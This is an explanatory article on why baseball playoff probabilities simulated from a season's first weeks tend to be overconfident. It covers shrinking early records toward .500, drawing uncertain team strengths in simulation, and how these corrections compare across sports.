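# Overconfidence in playoff probabilities simulated from the first weeks of a season

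## How a simulation turns early results into a playoff probability

A playoff probability is an estimate of how likely a team is to qualify for the playoffs, the rounds after the regular season that decide the championship. Several baseball sites publish one for every Major League team and update it daily. They usually simulate the remaining schedule thousands of times on a computer, with chance deciding each game. The playoff probability is the share of simulated seasons in which the team qualifies.

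Simulations can produce extreme probabilities very early in the season. In *Simulating MLB Seasons using Bayesian Inference and Random Walks*, Simon Cha (2025) started a simulation after 20 of the season's 162 games and got 90.9% for the San Diego Padres, 1.0% for the Pittsburgh Pirates and 0.2% for the Colorado Rockies. He suspected that these figures were too confident. Long-established systems, such as the one run by the statistics site FanGraphs, also produce extreme probabilities. In mid-April 2026, when most teams had played 15 or 16 games, FanGraphs gave the Los Angeles Dodgers 99.3%, the Chicago White Sox 0.4% and the Rockies 0.0%. The White Sox secured a playoff place on 24 September (CBS News, *White Sox clinch playoff spot with 9-1 rout of Royals*, 2026).

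These figures come from different steps of the calculation, and whether to believe an extreme early probability depends on which step produced it. FanGraphs (2026) already had the Dodgers at 99.1% before spring training, so their first 15 games had added almost nothing, and their probability came from forecasts of how their players would perform. The Padres' 90.9% came from the results of 20 games.

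### From team strength to a simulated season

The calculation starts with team strength, meaning the chance that a team would beat an average opponent. This can't be observed directly, and every system estimates it differently. The crudest estimate is the team's winning percentage so far. Many analysts prefer to start from runs, because margins of victory contain information that wins and losses alone leave out. The standard way to convert runs to wins is the Pythagorean expectation. Its simplest form divides the square of runs scored by the sum of the squares of runs scored and runs allowed, so a team that scores 800 and allows 700 has an expected winning percentage of .566. The analysis site Baseball Prospectus described a playoff simulation of its own that used a run-based record of this kind, adjusted for the quality of opponents. Baseball Reference (2024) uses each team's last 100 regular-season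 games, even if some are from the previous year, and then pulls the result towards the average.

Two strengths then have to become one win probability. Baseball systems commonly use log5, a formula from the baseball statistician Bill James. If A and B are the two teams' strengths, the chance that the first beats the second is

P = (A − AB) / (A + B − 2AB)

Baseball Prospectus worked through a game in Boston between the New York Yankees and the Boston Red Sox, with team strengths of .577 and .636. Home teams win somewhat more often, so the calculation subtracts .020 from the Yankees and adds .020 to the Red Sox, giving .557 and .656. The formula then gives the Yankees a 39.7% chance of winning, compared with 43.8% without the home adjustment. Against an exactly average opponent (.500), the formula returns the team's own strength, as it should by the definition of team strength.

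Log5 is a special case of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons. The model gives each side a positive score, and a side's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of the two. This is the same as log5 when each team's score is its odds. The Yankees' score is then .557/.443, or about 1.26, and the Red Sox's is .656/.344, or about 1.91, so the Yankees' chance of winning is 1.26/3.17, which is again .397. Statisticians can also use the model to estimate the scores from a list of results.

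Next, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below .397, the Yankees win. Otherwise, the Red Sox win. The program adds the result to the real standings and moves on to the next game. Simulating each game keeps the standings consistent, since every win for one team is a loss for another. An earlier version of the Baseball Prospectus report calculated each team's likely win total separately, which in effect allowed two rivals to both win the games between them.

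Once the program has simulated the last game, it applies the qualifying rules. Major League Baseball has 30 teams in two leagues, and six from each league qualify: the three division winners and three "wild cards", the teams with the best records among the rest. Since 2022 the league has settled ties without an extra game. *How to determine playoff tiebreakers* (2025), on the league's website, lists the tiebreakers in order, starting with the tied teams' record against each other, followed by their records within their divisions and leagues. These rules decided the last playoff place in both leagues in 2025. The Detroit Tigers qualified over the Houston Astros after each won 87 games, and the Cincinnati Reds qualified over the New York Mets after each won 83. Some simulations skip the tiebreakers. Davenport (2025), in *Postseason Odds*, credits each of two tied teams with half a place, a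 simplification that doesn't matter for odds calculated in April.

After completing one simulated season, the program repeats the process many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. Baseball Prospectus simulated a million seasons from the standings at the end of one August. The Mets made up 15 games on the Atlanta Braves with 33 left to play in 33 of those seasons, and the Rockies took the wild card in two.

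### FanGraphs' odds as a working example

FanGraphs simulates the season 20,000 times. According to its *Playoff Odds Explanation*, a 90% chance means that the team qualified in 18,000 of those simulations. Because the percentages are rounded, 100.0% means that a team qualified in at least 19,990 simulations, and 0.0% means that it qualified in fewer than ten. The Rockies' 0.0% in April 2026 therefore did not mean that they were mathematically eliminated.

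The site offers four versions of the odds, called modes, which differ only in how they estimate team strength. The main mode builds the estimate from individual players. According to FanGraphs' *The 2025 Playoff Odds Are Here!* (2025), the site averages two projection systems, ZiPS and Steamer, which forecast each player's performance, and weights the forecasts by how much it expects each player to play. A formula called BaseRuns converts the team's projected hitting and pitching into runs scored and allowed, and the Pythagorean expectation converts those runs into a winning percentage. The Dodgers' was .599 before the 2025 season. A second mode does much the same with ATC, a set of projections that itself combines several systems.

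The other two modes come from coolstandings.com, a site that FanGraphs took over. Appelman writes in *FanGraphs Now Featuring coolstandings.com Playoff Odds* that the site's makers called them "Smart" and "Dumb". Season-to-date mode ("Smart") estimates each team's strength from this year's statistics, with more weight on recent games. Coin-flip mode ("Dumb") gives each team a 50% chance of winning every remaining game, so teams differ only in their current wins and remaining schedules.

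In April, the mode that follows current results gives more extreme odds than the projections for some teams and less extreme odds for others. In FanGraphs' *MLB Playoff Odds* (2026), a season-to-date table from early April shows the Milwaukee Brewers at 83.6% after a 5–1 start and the Yankees at 83.2% after a 6–1 start. The same table has the Dodgers at 76.9% and the White Sox at 11.4%, both much less extreme than the 99.3% and 0.4% that the projections gave about a week and a half later. Games played in between account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it, because the projections had the Dodgers at 99.1% all along. Early in the year, season-to-date mode also includes statistics from the previous season, so it doesn't rely on current results alone.

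How much hangs on the strength estimate is easy to check by hand. Take a team that has won 13 of its first 20 games, and suppose that 87 wins will be enough to qualify. It needs 74 more from 142 games. If its strength is .500, it will on average finish with 84 wins, give or take about 6, and its chance of reaching 87 is roughly 34%. At .550 the chance is 78%. At .650, which is simply its record so far, the chance is above 99.9%. The team, its record and the schedule are the same in all three cases. (The sum ignores differences between opponents and treats the 87-win line as fixed, neither of which a real simulation would do.)

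The probability rises from 34% to near-certainty because the season is long. A difference of .050 in strength is hard to notice in any one game, but over 142 games it is worth about seven wins, more than the typical swing from luck. A long schedule therefore justifies confidence about a team whose strength is well known, but it also turns a small error in estimated strength into a large error in the playoff probability.

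### What it means for a probability to be overconfident

A site's playoff forecasts are calibrated if about 70% of the teams it gives a 70% chance qualify over the years, and likewise for every other probability. Overconfident forecasts are closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify. A site would be overconfident at both ends if only 75% of the teams it gave a 90% chance qualified, while 15% of those it gave a 5% chance did.

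Both words describe collections of forecasts. A team at 0.4% should qualify about once in 250 tries, so the White Sox's season can't show whether the figure was wrong or 2026 was that one time. Finding out requires forecasts for many teams over many seasons. Ben Clemens did this check for FanGraphs in 2025 and found that the site's odds were somewhat too certain in March and April.

A forecast needs more than calibration to be useful. Twelve of the 30 teams qualify each year, so a forecaster who gave every team a 40% chance every day would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish strong teams from weak ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell teams apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a team qualifies and 0 if it misses. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores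 0.01 if the team qualifies and 0.81 if it misses, while a 60% forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36. A forecaster who always gives 40% averages 0.24.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalises exaggeration. Suppose a team's real chance is 75%. A forecast of 75% will score 0.1875 on average and a forecast of 90% will score 0.21, which is worse because lower scores are better. Without squaring, the 75% forecast averages 0.375, the 90% forecast averages 0.30, and a forecast of 100% does best with 0.25. Clemens had used the unsquared measure in an earlier review of the FanGraphs odds and dropped it because it penalised big misses too lightly.

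### Simulation error and model error

A simulated probability can be off for two unrelated reasons. One is simulation error, which arises because the computer runs a limited number of seasons. It is calculated in the same way as an opinion poll's sampling error. If a team makes the playoffs in a share p of n simulated seasons, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This is the typical distance between the simulated share and the share that endless runs would give. For a 90% figure from 20,000 runs, it is about 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the number Cha used, it is about 1 point, so a repeat of his simulation would probably have put the Padres between 89% and 93%. With a million runs, it is 0.03 points.

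Model error is the rest of the error, which comes from wrong strengths, a wrong formula, or real events such as injuries and trades that the program leaves out. More runs do not reduce it. In the example of the 13–7 team, choosing a strength of .650 when the truth was .550 moved the answer by about 22 percentage points, roughly a hundred times the simulation error of a 20,000-run system. FanGraphs' *Playoff Odds*, an older guide to the site's odds, warned that they are only as good as their inputs and recommended treating each figure as the centre of a range. The published tables still give each figure to a tenth of a percentage point, and readers can easily assume the forecast is that accurate.

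False certainty can enter this procedure before the first simulated game. Twenty games is a small sample, so an estimate that takes a 13–7 start at face value counts good luck as strength. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the sample is smaller. Even a sensible estimate can produce false certainty if the program treats it as exact. A fixed-strength simulation gives a .550 team the same strength in every simulated season, although its true strength might be .520 or .580, so the final records vary only with the luck of individual games. FanGraphs' odds worked this way in 2025, when Clemens described a plan in *An Even Newer Way of Looking at Depth* (2025) to vary each team's strength from one simulated season to the next. Davenport already runs a drawn-strength simulation, which shrinks each estimate towards .500 and then,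 before every simulated season, draws a new strength for each team from a range around it. A hot simulation can add false certainty in another way, because it changes a team's rating after each simulated game, so a few lucky wins in simulated May make the team a stronger favourite in simulated June. Cha, whose program recalculates winning percentages in this way, suspected that it compounded early trends. But the same feedback also spreads out the final records, which pulls probabilities back towards the middle, and which effect is larger depends on how the update works.

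## How little the first weeks reveal about a team

Luck can greatly affect a team's record over 20 games. A .550 team wins 11 of them on average, but it wins eight or fewer about one time in eight. An average team wins 14 or more about one time in 17, so in a league of 30 identical teams, one or two would probably start 14–6 or better and be indistinguishable from strong teams in the standings.

### Luck and strength in a record

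Estimating strength from a record requires two quantities: how much records vary through luck, and how much the teams' strengths vary. The first is easy to calculate. Treat each game as a coin flip that counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The variance of one flip (its average squared distance from the mean) is 0.25. Averaging over n games divides the variance by n, so luck alone gives a winning percentage a standard deviation of

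√(0.25/n)

The standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean, and about two-thirds of results fall within it. For the winning percentage of a team with an even chance in each game, it is .112 after 20 games, .071 after 50 and .039 after 162. These figures change little for teams that are better or worse than .500, since even a .600 team has 96% of a fair coin's variance.

The baseball statistician Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, checked the full-season figure by simulating 1,000 seasons in which every team was equally strong. Luck alone gave the win totals a standard deviation of 6.35, against 6.36 from the formula. Real win totals from 2011 to 2016 had a standard deviation of 10.95, and the excess comes from differences in strength. If luck and strength are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of strength is √(10.95²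 − 6.36²), or 8.9 wins. Palmer puts it at about 9 wins since 1971, or .055 in winning percentage.

Birnbaum (2005), in *Which Great Teams Were Just Lucky?*, used a different method and reached a similar figure for the spread of talent, 8.5 wins. He estimated each team's luck from its players' unusually good or bad seasons and from the timing of its hits and runs.

After 20 games, the standard deviation in teams' records is .112 from luck and .055 from differences in strength. The variance from luck is about four times as large, so strength accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the standings.

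### How far to shrink a record

Before the season, someone who knows nothing about a team can only guess .500. The average squared error of that guess is the variance of strength, .055². Once the team has played n games, its record is a second estimate, with an average squared error of 0.25/n. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its squared error. The weights are therefore n/0.25 for the record and 1/.055² for the .500 guess. Multiplying both by 0.25 leaves n for the record and a constant, k, for the guess:

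estimated strength = .500 + n/(n + k) × (record − .500)

k = 0.25/.055² ≈ 83

The constant k is the luck variance of a single game divided by the variance of team strength. Shrinking a record toward the average is the same as adding k games of .500 baseball to it. When n equals k, the record and the average count equally.

An analyst who publishes as Tom Tango had long used this rule, adding 74 games. Phil Birnbaum doubted that the same number could suit both an 8-game and a 162-game record, because he expected a smaller sample to need fewer added games. He then worked through the algebra, which *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) reproduces, and found that the rule was exactly right. The luck variance of a record is 0.25/n, and the n cancels out. Because the number of added games stays fixed, the estimate shrinks less toward .500 as real games accumulate. FanGraphs' *Elo vs. Regression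 to the Mean* adds 70 games to each of two .600 records. A 15–10 start gives an estimated strength of .526, and a 60–40 record gives .559.

A team that starts 14–6 has a winning percentage of .700. With k at 83, the weight on its record is 20/103, or about 0.19, and its estimated strength is about .539. Adding 41.5 wins and 41.5 losses to its record gives the same estimate. At that strength, the team would win about 76 or 77 of its remaining 142 games and finish with 90 or 91 wins, compared with about 113 if it kept winning at .700.

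The .539 is itself uncertain. Before the season, the standard deviation of the team's strength was .055, and after 20 games it is still about .049. Three weeks of results have removed only a tenth of the uncertainty. Roughly one in five teams that start 14–6 are actually below average, and only about one in ten are as good as .600. (These figures assume that strengths follow a bell curve, and that the only thing known about the team is its record. A preseason projection can take the place of .500 as the starting guess.)

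Other analysts use slightly different constants. Paine, in *How to Predict MLB Records From Early Results*, adds 67 games, based on seasons since 1998. That puts the 14–6 team at .546, while Tango's 74 puts it at .543. These differences are small compared with the gap between either estimate and the team's .700 record.

Early wins count in the standings, whatever they reveal about strength. FanGraphs' *Yes, Pennants Can Be Lost in April* compared its ZiPS forecasts before the 2026 season with those a week into it. No team's estimated strength had moved by more than .007, yet the Yankees' playoff probability had risen by 8 points and the Boston Red Sox's had fallen by almost 9, mainly because the Red Sox now had ground to make up. The 14–6 team likewise keeps its four wins above an even record. Even with a strength of exactly .500, it would finish with 85 wins on average instead of 81, which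 alone justifies some increase in its playoff probability.

### Why the best starts are the luckiest

Luck favours no team in advance, but the teams at the top of the standings have had good luck on average, because a team can get there by being strong, lucky or both. The 14–6 team has won four more games than an average team would have. By the shrinkage formula, strength accounts for about 0.8 of those four wins and luck for about 3.2. Similarly, a 6–14 team has probably had bad luck and is probably better than its record.

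The effect lasts all season, though it weakens. In a second simulation, Palmer gave the teams different strengths, with a standard deviation of 9 wins. Teams that won 98 to 100 games had an average strength of 92.5 wins, and 87% of them had won more games than their strength was worth. Luck accounted for about a third of their margin over .500, compared with four-fifths for a team that starts 14–6.

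The 1993 Philadelphia Phillies may be a real example. They won 97 games and their league's championship after finishing last in their division the year before. In 1994 they finished second to last with mostly the same players. Birnbaum estimated that in 1993 they were a .500 team with 16 wins' worth of good luck, much of it from hitters who had unusually good years at the same time. His method can't separate luck from a real improvement that lasted only one season, so 16 may be too high. He also judged that 35 of the 41 World Series winners from 1960 to 2001 were lucky in the regular season.

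A simulation that treats early records as accurate measures of team strength will usually overrate the teams at the top and underrate those at the bottom. Both errors push playoff probabilities towards the extremes.

### What happened to early records in past seasons

The formula rests on assumptions about luck, which can be tested directly against past seasons. Clay Davenport published such a test at Baseball Prospectus in 2004, using nearly 1,900 team seasons of at least 150 games. After every tenth game, he compared each team's record so far with its record over the rest of the season and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the share of a team's distance from .500 that persisted. It would be 1 if teams kept up their early pace and 0 if early records meant nothing. He did the same for run-based records, which he calculated with the Pythagorean expectation. The last column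 here gives the weight from the shrinkage formula with k at 83.

| Games played | Slope, actual record | Slope, run-based record | Formula, k = 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .176 | .231 | .11 |
| 20 | .293 | .355 | .19 |
| 50 | .550 | .613 | .38 |
| 100 | .759 | .813 | .55 |

Less than a third of a team's distance from .500 after 20 games persisted over the rest of the season. Run-based records persisted more because they contain less luck. At that point, they predicted the rest of the season better for 1,060 teams, while the actual record did better for 823. Until he ran these regressions, Davenport had used run-based records in his playoff simulation without shrinking them toward .500.

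Davenport's line for actual records puts a 14–6 team at .558, higher than the formula's .539. Its slope of .293 after 20 games corresponds to a k of about 48. The main reason for the gap is probably the age of his data. His sample is about as large as it would be if it began in 1901, and baseball teams used to be much less evenly matched. Palmer puts the spread of strength at about 13 wins for the first half of the twentieth century, against 9 since 1971. As FanGraphs' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* explains, a wider spread of talent calls for less shrinkage, because an outstanding record is then more likely to belong to an outstanding team. Averaging the variances for Palmer's decades from 1901 to 2003, weighted by the number of teams, gives a spread of about .074 and a k of about 46, very close to the 48 implied by Davenport's slope.

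Era explains only part of the pattern in the table. If k were constant, every slope would imply the same value, but the slope after 50 games implies about 41 and the slope after 100 games about 32. The implied value probably falls because losing teams often trade good players to contenders in midseason, which widens the gap between strong and weak teams and makes late records persist more than the formula predicts. This has little effect on forecasts made in April.

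Results from more recent seasons are close to what the formula gives. FanGraphs' *Of runs and wins* compared teams' records in consecutive months from 1970 to 2012. Teams that played between .700 and .750 in one month played .557 in the next, and over all teams about 25% of the distance from .500 carried over. For a month of 26 games, the formula with k at 83 gives 24%. Paine's *Your MLB Team Just Started Hot (Or Cold)* compared April records with final records, which include the April games, in seasons since 1996. He found that a team's April winning percentage had to be moved about 62% of the way to .500 to predict the final one. If April is also assumed to have 26 games, the formula gives 64%.

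The value of k can still change over time. According to FanGraphs' *The State of League Parity*, the standard deviation of final winning percentages rose to .098 in 2019 and then stayed around .090 through 2022. Subtracting luck leaves a spread in team strength of .08 to .09, which puts k between about 31 and 38. A 14–6 start in such a league would suggest a strength of .57 to .58.

The baseball writer Sheehan (2026) found a gap of .247 between the best and worst records on 22 June 2026, compared with .394 to .425 on the same date in the previous four years. Teams had played about 77 games each, and by then luck alone would give 30 identical teams a gap of about .23. The gap between two teams is a crude measure, and a league with Palmer's usual spread of strength could occasionally produce one that small. But a forecaster in April doesn't know which kind of season is coming, and has to take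 k from an average of past seasons.

### What a few weeks are worth in other leagues

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, compared baseball with the National Football League (NFL), the National Basketball Association (NBA) and the National Hockey League (NHL). They inferred team strengths from betting odds on nearly every game over about a decade, after checking that teams won about as often as the odds implied. Odds contain more information than a result because they show how likely a win was rather than only who won.

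Their model measures strength in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a team's odds of beating an average opponent on neutral ground. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, and 1 means 73%. Near 50%, dividing the log-odds by four gives roughly how far the win probability is from .500, so k is about 4 divided by the squared spread. The next table applies this to their estimates, and its last column shows the weight that the shrinkage formula would give a team's record after four weeks.

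| League | Spread of strength (log-odds) | k, in games | Games in four weeks | Weight on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | .660 | 9 | 13 | .59 |
| NFL | .559 | 13 | 4 | .24 |
| MLB | .182 | 121 | 24 | .17 |
| NHL | .246 | 66 | 12 | .15 |

After four weeks, basketball is the only one of the four sports in which a team's record deserves more weight than the league average. A 10–3 basketball team has an estimated strength of about .66, while a 16–8 baseball team and an 8–4 hockey team are both at about .53, and a 3–1 football team is at about .56. One football game is as informative as nine or ten baseball games by these estimates, but a baseball team plays about six times as many games in a month. Over a whole season, records in the two sports are nearly equally informative. In football, baseball and hockey, a record deserves half the weight after about three-quarters of the season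 or slightly more.

Baseball's k of 121 is higher than the 83 from win totals, and would put the 14–6 team at .528. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since the table measures the spread of estimated strengths, which usually vary less than true strengths. But the comparison between leagues doesn't depend on betting odds. From win totals alone, Palmer put the spread of strength at about .150 in basketball and .140 in football, which gives k values of about 11 and 13.

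The leagues differ so much because luck affects the result of a single game more in some sports than in others. Lopez and colleagues simulated games on neutral ground between randomly drawn pairs of teams. In the median pairing, the better team had a 67% chance of winning in the NBA, 64% in the NFL, 57% in the NHL and 56% in baseball. Hockey has an extra source of luck, because about a quarter of games go to overtime or a shootout, where both teams have a nearly equal chance of winning.

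Wolfson and Koopmeiners (2015), in *Who's good this year?*, found a similar ranking from game results alone. They fitted Bradley–Terry and victory-margin models to a random part of each season and predicted the winners of the other games. An eighth of the games (about 20 per team in baseball) gave the models substantial information about team strength in the NBA but much less in the other three leagues. NBA predictions stopped improving after 25 to 30 games per team, while NFL predictions usually kept improving until late in the season. In baseball, the models never picked more than 58% of winners, even with 140 games per team. Games between nearly equal teams are hard to predict even when the teams' strengths are well known, so this low accuracy doesn't prove that baseball records are uninformative.

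Early records also go out of date, faster in some sports than in others. Lopez and colleagues estimated that a team's strength typically changes from one week to the next by .027 in log-odds in baseball, .053 in hockey, .147 in football and .166 in basketball. For a team near .500, that changes the chance of beating an average opponent by about .007 a week in baseball and about .04 in football and basketball. Injuries and rested players matter more in basketball, where few players are on the court at a time. In football, four weeks of such changes would typically move a team's chance of beating an average opponent by about .07, half the spread between teams, so a September record is partly out of date by October. In baseball, the chance would typically move by less than .015 in that time. A baseball team's April record is a poor guide to the summer mainly because so much of it was luck.

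## Treating an estimated team strength as if it were known

Davenport's original simulation, introduced in Baseball Prospectus' *Return of the Playoff Odds Report*, gave each team one strength and used it in all one million simulated seasons. He knew that these strengths were estimates, but he expected the random results of the simulated games to supply enough variation. Several professional simulators wrote to him to disagree and eventually persuaded him, as he explained in a later article for Baseball Prospectus.

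His correspondents were right because luck and errors in estimated strength add up differently. Luck in one game doesn't affect luck in the next, so much of it cancels over a long schedule, but an error in strength repeats in every game. Suppose a program rates a team .050 too high. Over 36 games, the error adds 1.8 wins to the team's projected total, well within the typical swing of 3 wins from luck. Over 144 games, the error quadruples to 7.2 wins, while the typical swing only doubles to 6.

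A simulation that fixes a team's strength at its estimated value accounts for luck in the games but not for error in the estimate. As a result, the team's simulated final records are too close together, and too many of them fall on the same side of the qualifying line.

### How much variation a fixed strength leaves out

Suppose a team has N games left and its strength is uncertain, with a mean of m and a standard deviation of t. If all its opponents are average, the variance of its remaining wins is

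N·m(1 − m) + N(N − 1)·t²

The term N·m(1 − m) is the variance due to luck, the same as for the number of heads in N independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability m. A fixed-strength simulation includes only this part of the variance.

The term N(N − 1)·t² comes from pairs of games. The same unknown strength applies to every game on the schedule, so a team that wins one game is a little more likely to be strong, and so more likely to win any other. The covariance of two games, which measures how much their results vary together, is t². N games form N(N − 1) pairs, counting each pair in both orders. With only one game left, there are no pairs and the term is zero.

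The team that started 14–6 has 142 games left, and shrinking its record towards the average gave an estimated strength of .539 with a standard deviation of .049. Luck contributes about 35 to the variance of its remaining wins, and uncertainty about its strength contributes about 49. The standard deviation of its remaining wins is therefore 9.2, compared with 5.9 if its strength is treated as known.

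Uncertainty about team strength matters less relative to luck as the season goes on. After n games, the shrinkage formula gives a variance t² of about 0.25/(n + k), so with N games left the strength term is roughly N/(n + k) times the luck term. With k at 83, that ratio is nearly 2 before the season, 1.4 after 20 games, 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.1 after 140 games. The two terms are equal after about 40 games. A simulation that treats team strength as fixed is therefore most overconfident in April and only slightly overconfident by mid-September.

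The NBA has the largest gap of the four major leagues. With the values of k from betting odds, the ratio after four weeks is about 3 in the NBA and between 0.75 and 1 in the other three. Early records are more informative in basketball, but luck matters so much less there that most of the remaining uncertainty is still about team strength.

### The 14–6 team's chances

Suppose again that 87 wins are enough to qualify, so the 14–6 team needs 73 more. The table compares its chances with and without each correction. (The calculation uses a bell curve and counts everything above 86.5 as at least 87 wins.)

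| Estimated strength | Treatment | Final wins, mean | Standard deviation | Chance of 87 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .700, its record so far | Fixed | 113.4 | 5.5 | above 99.9% |
| .700 | Drawn, t = .102 | 113.4 | 15.5 | 96% |
| .539, shrunk | Fixed | 90.5 | 5.9 | 75% |
| .539 | Drawn, t = .049 | 90.5 | 9.2 | 67% |

Shrinkage has the larger effect here. It lowers the team's chance by about 25 percentage points, and drawing the strength at random lowers it by another 8. Drawing without shrinkage has little effect, even with a t of .102, the full standard deviation due to luck in a .700 team's record over 20 games, because it widens the range of final records but leaves its centre at 113 wins.

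Drawing team strength matters more for teams closer to certainty. With the same two standard deviations, 5.9 and 9.2 wins, a fixed-strength chance of 99% becomes about 93%, 90% becomes 80%, and 5% becomes 14%. A system that already estimates strength sensibly, for example from player projections, would gain little from more shrinkage. Most of its remaining overconfidence may come from treating those estimates as exact.

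The 87-win line is reasonable but uncertain. FanGraphs' *The Official (And Hopefully Not Too Erroneous) 2026 ZiPS Projected Standings* (2026) is based on a million simulated seasons, in which the last qualifier in each league won a median of about 86 games, and between about 82 and 91 in 80% of the seasons. If the line varies that much, the two shrunk estimates fall to about 72% and 66%, so a simulation of the whole league would show a slightly smaller gap between them.

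### One game and a best-of-three series

*Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey Using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (Whelan and Wodon, 2020) examines a best-of-three playoff series between Cornell and Quinnipiac in March 2018. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fitted the season's results were 415.3 for Cornell and 93.3 for Quinnipiac, which gives Cornell an 81.7% chance of winning a single game. If that figure were exact, Cornell would have a 91.1% chance of winning the series.

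The scores were estimates from a season of 30 to 40 games. Whelan and Wodon replaced them with a posterior, which weights each possible strength by how plausible it is given the results. They approximated it with a bell curve centered on the best-fitting log-odds. Cornell's chance of winning fell to 80.0% in one game and 88.2% in the series.

The one-game figure falls because a win probability can't exceed 100%, so overestimating a strong favourite's advantage lowers its true chance by more than an equal underestimate raises it. Cornell's chance would be 88% if its advantage were half a unit of log-odds larger than estimated, and 73% if it were half a unit smaller. These average 80.5%, below the 81.7% calculated from the estimate itself.

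The drop in Cornell's single-game chance accounts for only about half of the drop in its series chance. A team with a known 80.0% chance in every game would win 89.6% of best-of-three series, but Cornell's figure is 88.2%. The remaining 1.4-point drop occurs because the games are no longer independent. If Cornell loses the opener, it is probably weaker than its rating, so it is more likely to lose again.

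Whelan and Wodon also checked the bell curve using importance sampling, which draws strengths from the curve and then weights each draw to correct the curve's error in its probability. In repeated runs of 20,000 draws, Cornell's chance of winning was between 81.4% and 81.9% in one game and between 89.5% and 89.9% in the series. The one-game figure returned to its original value because the exact posterior is shifted slightly in Cornell's favour, which happens to offset the earlier fall. The series figure is still about 1.4 points below 91.1%, and nearly all of that difference now comes from the dependence between games. These estimates are a little unsteady because the heaviest draw in each run counted as much as 80 to 140 average ones.

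The correction is only a point and a half because a three-game series has just three pairs of games. The same dependence exists between every pair of the 142 games remaining in a baseball season, so its effect is larger there.

Wodon's website College Hockey News publishes each team's chance of reaching the national tournament, based on 20,000 simulations that hold each team's strength fixed. He and Whelan proposed drawing the strengths of all 60 teams together before each simulated season. They have to be drawn together because the results link the teams. For example, if Cornell's opponents were stronger than estimated, Cornell was too.

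Their test on real results couldn't show whether the change would help. They compared the fixed, unshrunk ratings with a version that shrank the ratings slightly and allowed for uncertainty, but the 255 tournament games from 2003 to 2019 were too few to distinguish the two. The tournament is also a weak test of a correction for uncertain strength, because teams enter it with nearly a full season of results.

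### Davenport's four versions

Baseball has a fuller comparison. After his correspondents persuaded him, Davenport recalculated the playoff odds for 1 July 2004 in four ways:

- The original version used each team's run-based record without shrinkage.
- The next version shrank that record with the regressions he had fitted to past seasons.
- A third version also added a random number between −.100 and +.100 to each team's strength before every simulated season.
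- The final version replaced that flat range with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of .100, and kept every strength between .250 and .750.

| Team | Original | Shrunk | Shrunk, flat draw | Shrunk, normal draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Yankees | 98.4% | 97.5% | 89.2% | 78.1% |
| Chicago White Sox | 91.6% | 84.0% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
| Boston Red Sox | 50.1% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 43.6% |
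| Anaheim Angels | 18.1% | 21.4% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Minnesota Twins | 5.2% | 11.0% | 18.9% | 22.7% |

Shrinkage took about 8 points off the White Sox's chance, while the flat draw took off 16 and the normal draw another 10. For the 14–6 team, shrinkage mattered more than drawing. One reason for the difference is that teams had played about 76 games by 1 July. At that stage, Davenport's regressions keep nearly three-quarters of the distance between a run-based record and .500, so shrinkage has less to correct.

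Extra uncertainty pulls teams' playoff chances towards roughly the league average. The number of playoff places is fixed, so the chances in a league always add up to the same total. In 2004 the American League had four places for 14 teams, an average of 29% each. Baseball Prospectus described the new probabilities as moving closer to 50%, but the Red Sox started at 50.1% and moved away from it.

### Counting the same luck twice

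The other reason drawing had such a large effect is that the final draw was too wide. A standard deviation of .100 is larger than the spread of strength across the league, which is about .055 in modern baseball and about .074 over the long period that Davenport's data probably covered. Guessing .500 for every team would give a smaller expected error. Davenport admitted that .100 sounded high, but he believed the data required it.

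Davenport had taken the figure from the standard errors of his regressions, which ranged from .075 to .130 depending on how many games teams had played. Those errors measure how far the predictions missed each team's actual record over the rest of the season, which includes the luck of the remaining games. By using the whole error as uncertainty about strength and then simulating every game at random, he counted that luck twice. The problem is greatest late in the year. With 22 games left, luck alone gives a winning percentage a standard deviation of .107, so it would account for most of an error of .130.

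The correction is to subtract the variance of luck. About 86 games remained on 1 July, enough for a luck standard deviation of .054. If the total error at that point really was .100, the uncertainty about strength was

√(.100² − .054²) ≈ .084

But .100 was a round figure for the whole season and was probably too high for July. The total error should be smallest between about a third and halfway through the season, when the record is fairly informative and enough games remain for luck to even out. That makes .075 a better guess for 1 July, and subtracting luck from it leaves .052. The shrinkage formula gives .045 with a k of 46, the value that suits the wider spread of strength in Davenport's data.

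The right standard deviation was therefore probably about .05, half of what the final version used. The flat draw, with a standard deviation of .058, was much closer. Over the remaining 86 games, the final version gave an average team's win total a standard deviation of 9.7, when about 6.3 would have been appropriate.

Interpolating between Davenport's versions gives the White Sox a chance of roughly 70% to 75%. If that estimate is right, his original 91.6% was 17 to 22 points too high, and his final 58.6% was 11 to 16 points too low.

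Davenport planned to let the width of the distribution from which he drew team strengths vary with the number of games played. In 2025 he was still drawing strengths at random in the simulation on his own website. *Improving the Odds* describes a later version of Baseball Prospectus' simulation that gives each team a single expected winning percentage, blended from its record and player forecasts, with no random draw of team strength.

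### Injuries, trades and other changes

So far, t has covered only uncertainty about how good a team is now. Teams also get better and worse, so a simulation run in April has to allow for future changes in strength.

In baseball, these changes usually add little uncertainty. Lopez and colleagues used betting odds to estimate a typical weekly change of about .007 in winning percentage. If the changes are independent from week to week, they would typically move the 14–6 team's average strength over its remaining 22 weeks by about .018. Variances add, so t rises only from .049 to .053, and the team's chance falls from 67% to 66%. In basketball, the same calculation after four weeks gives a typical change of about .09, nearly as large as the .11 of uncertainty that remains after a team's first 13 games.

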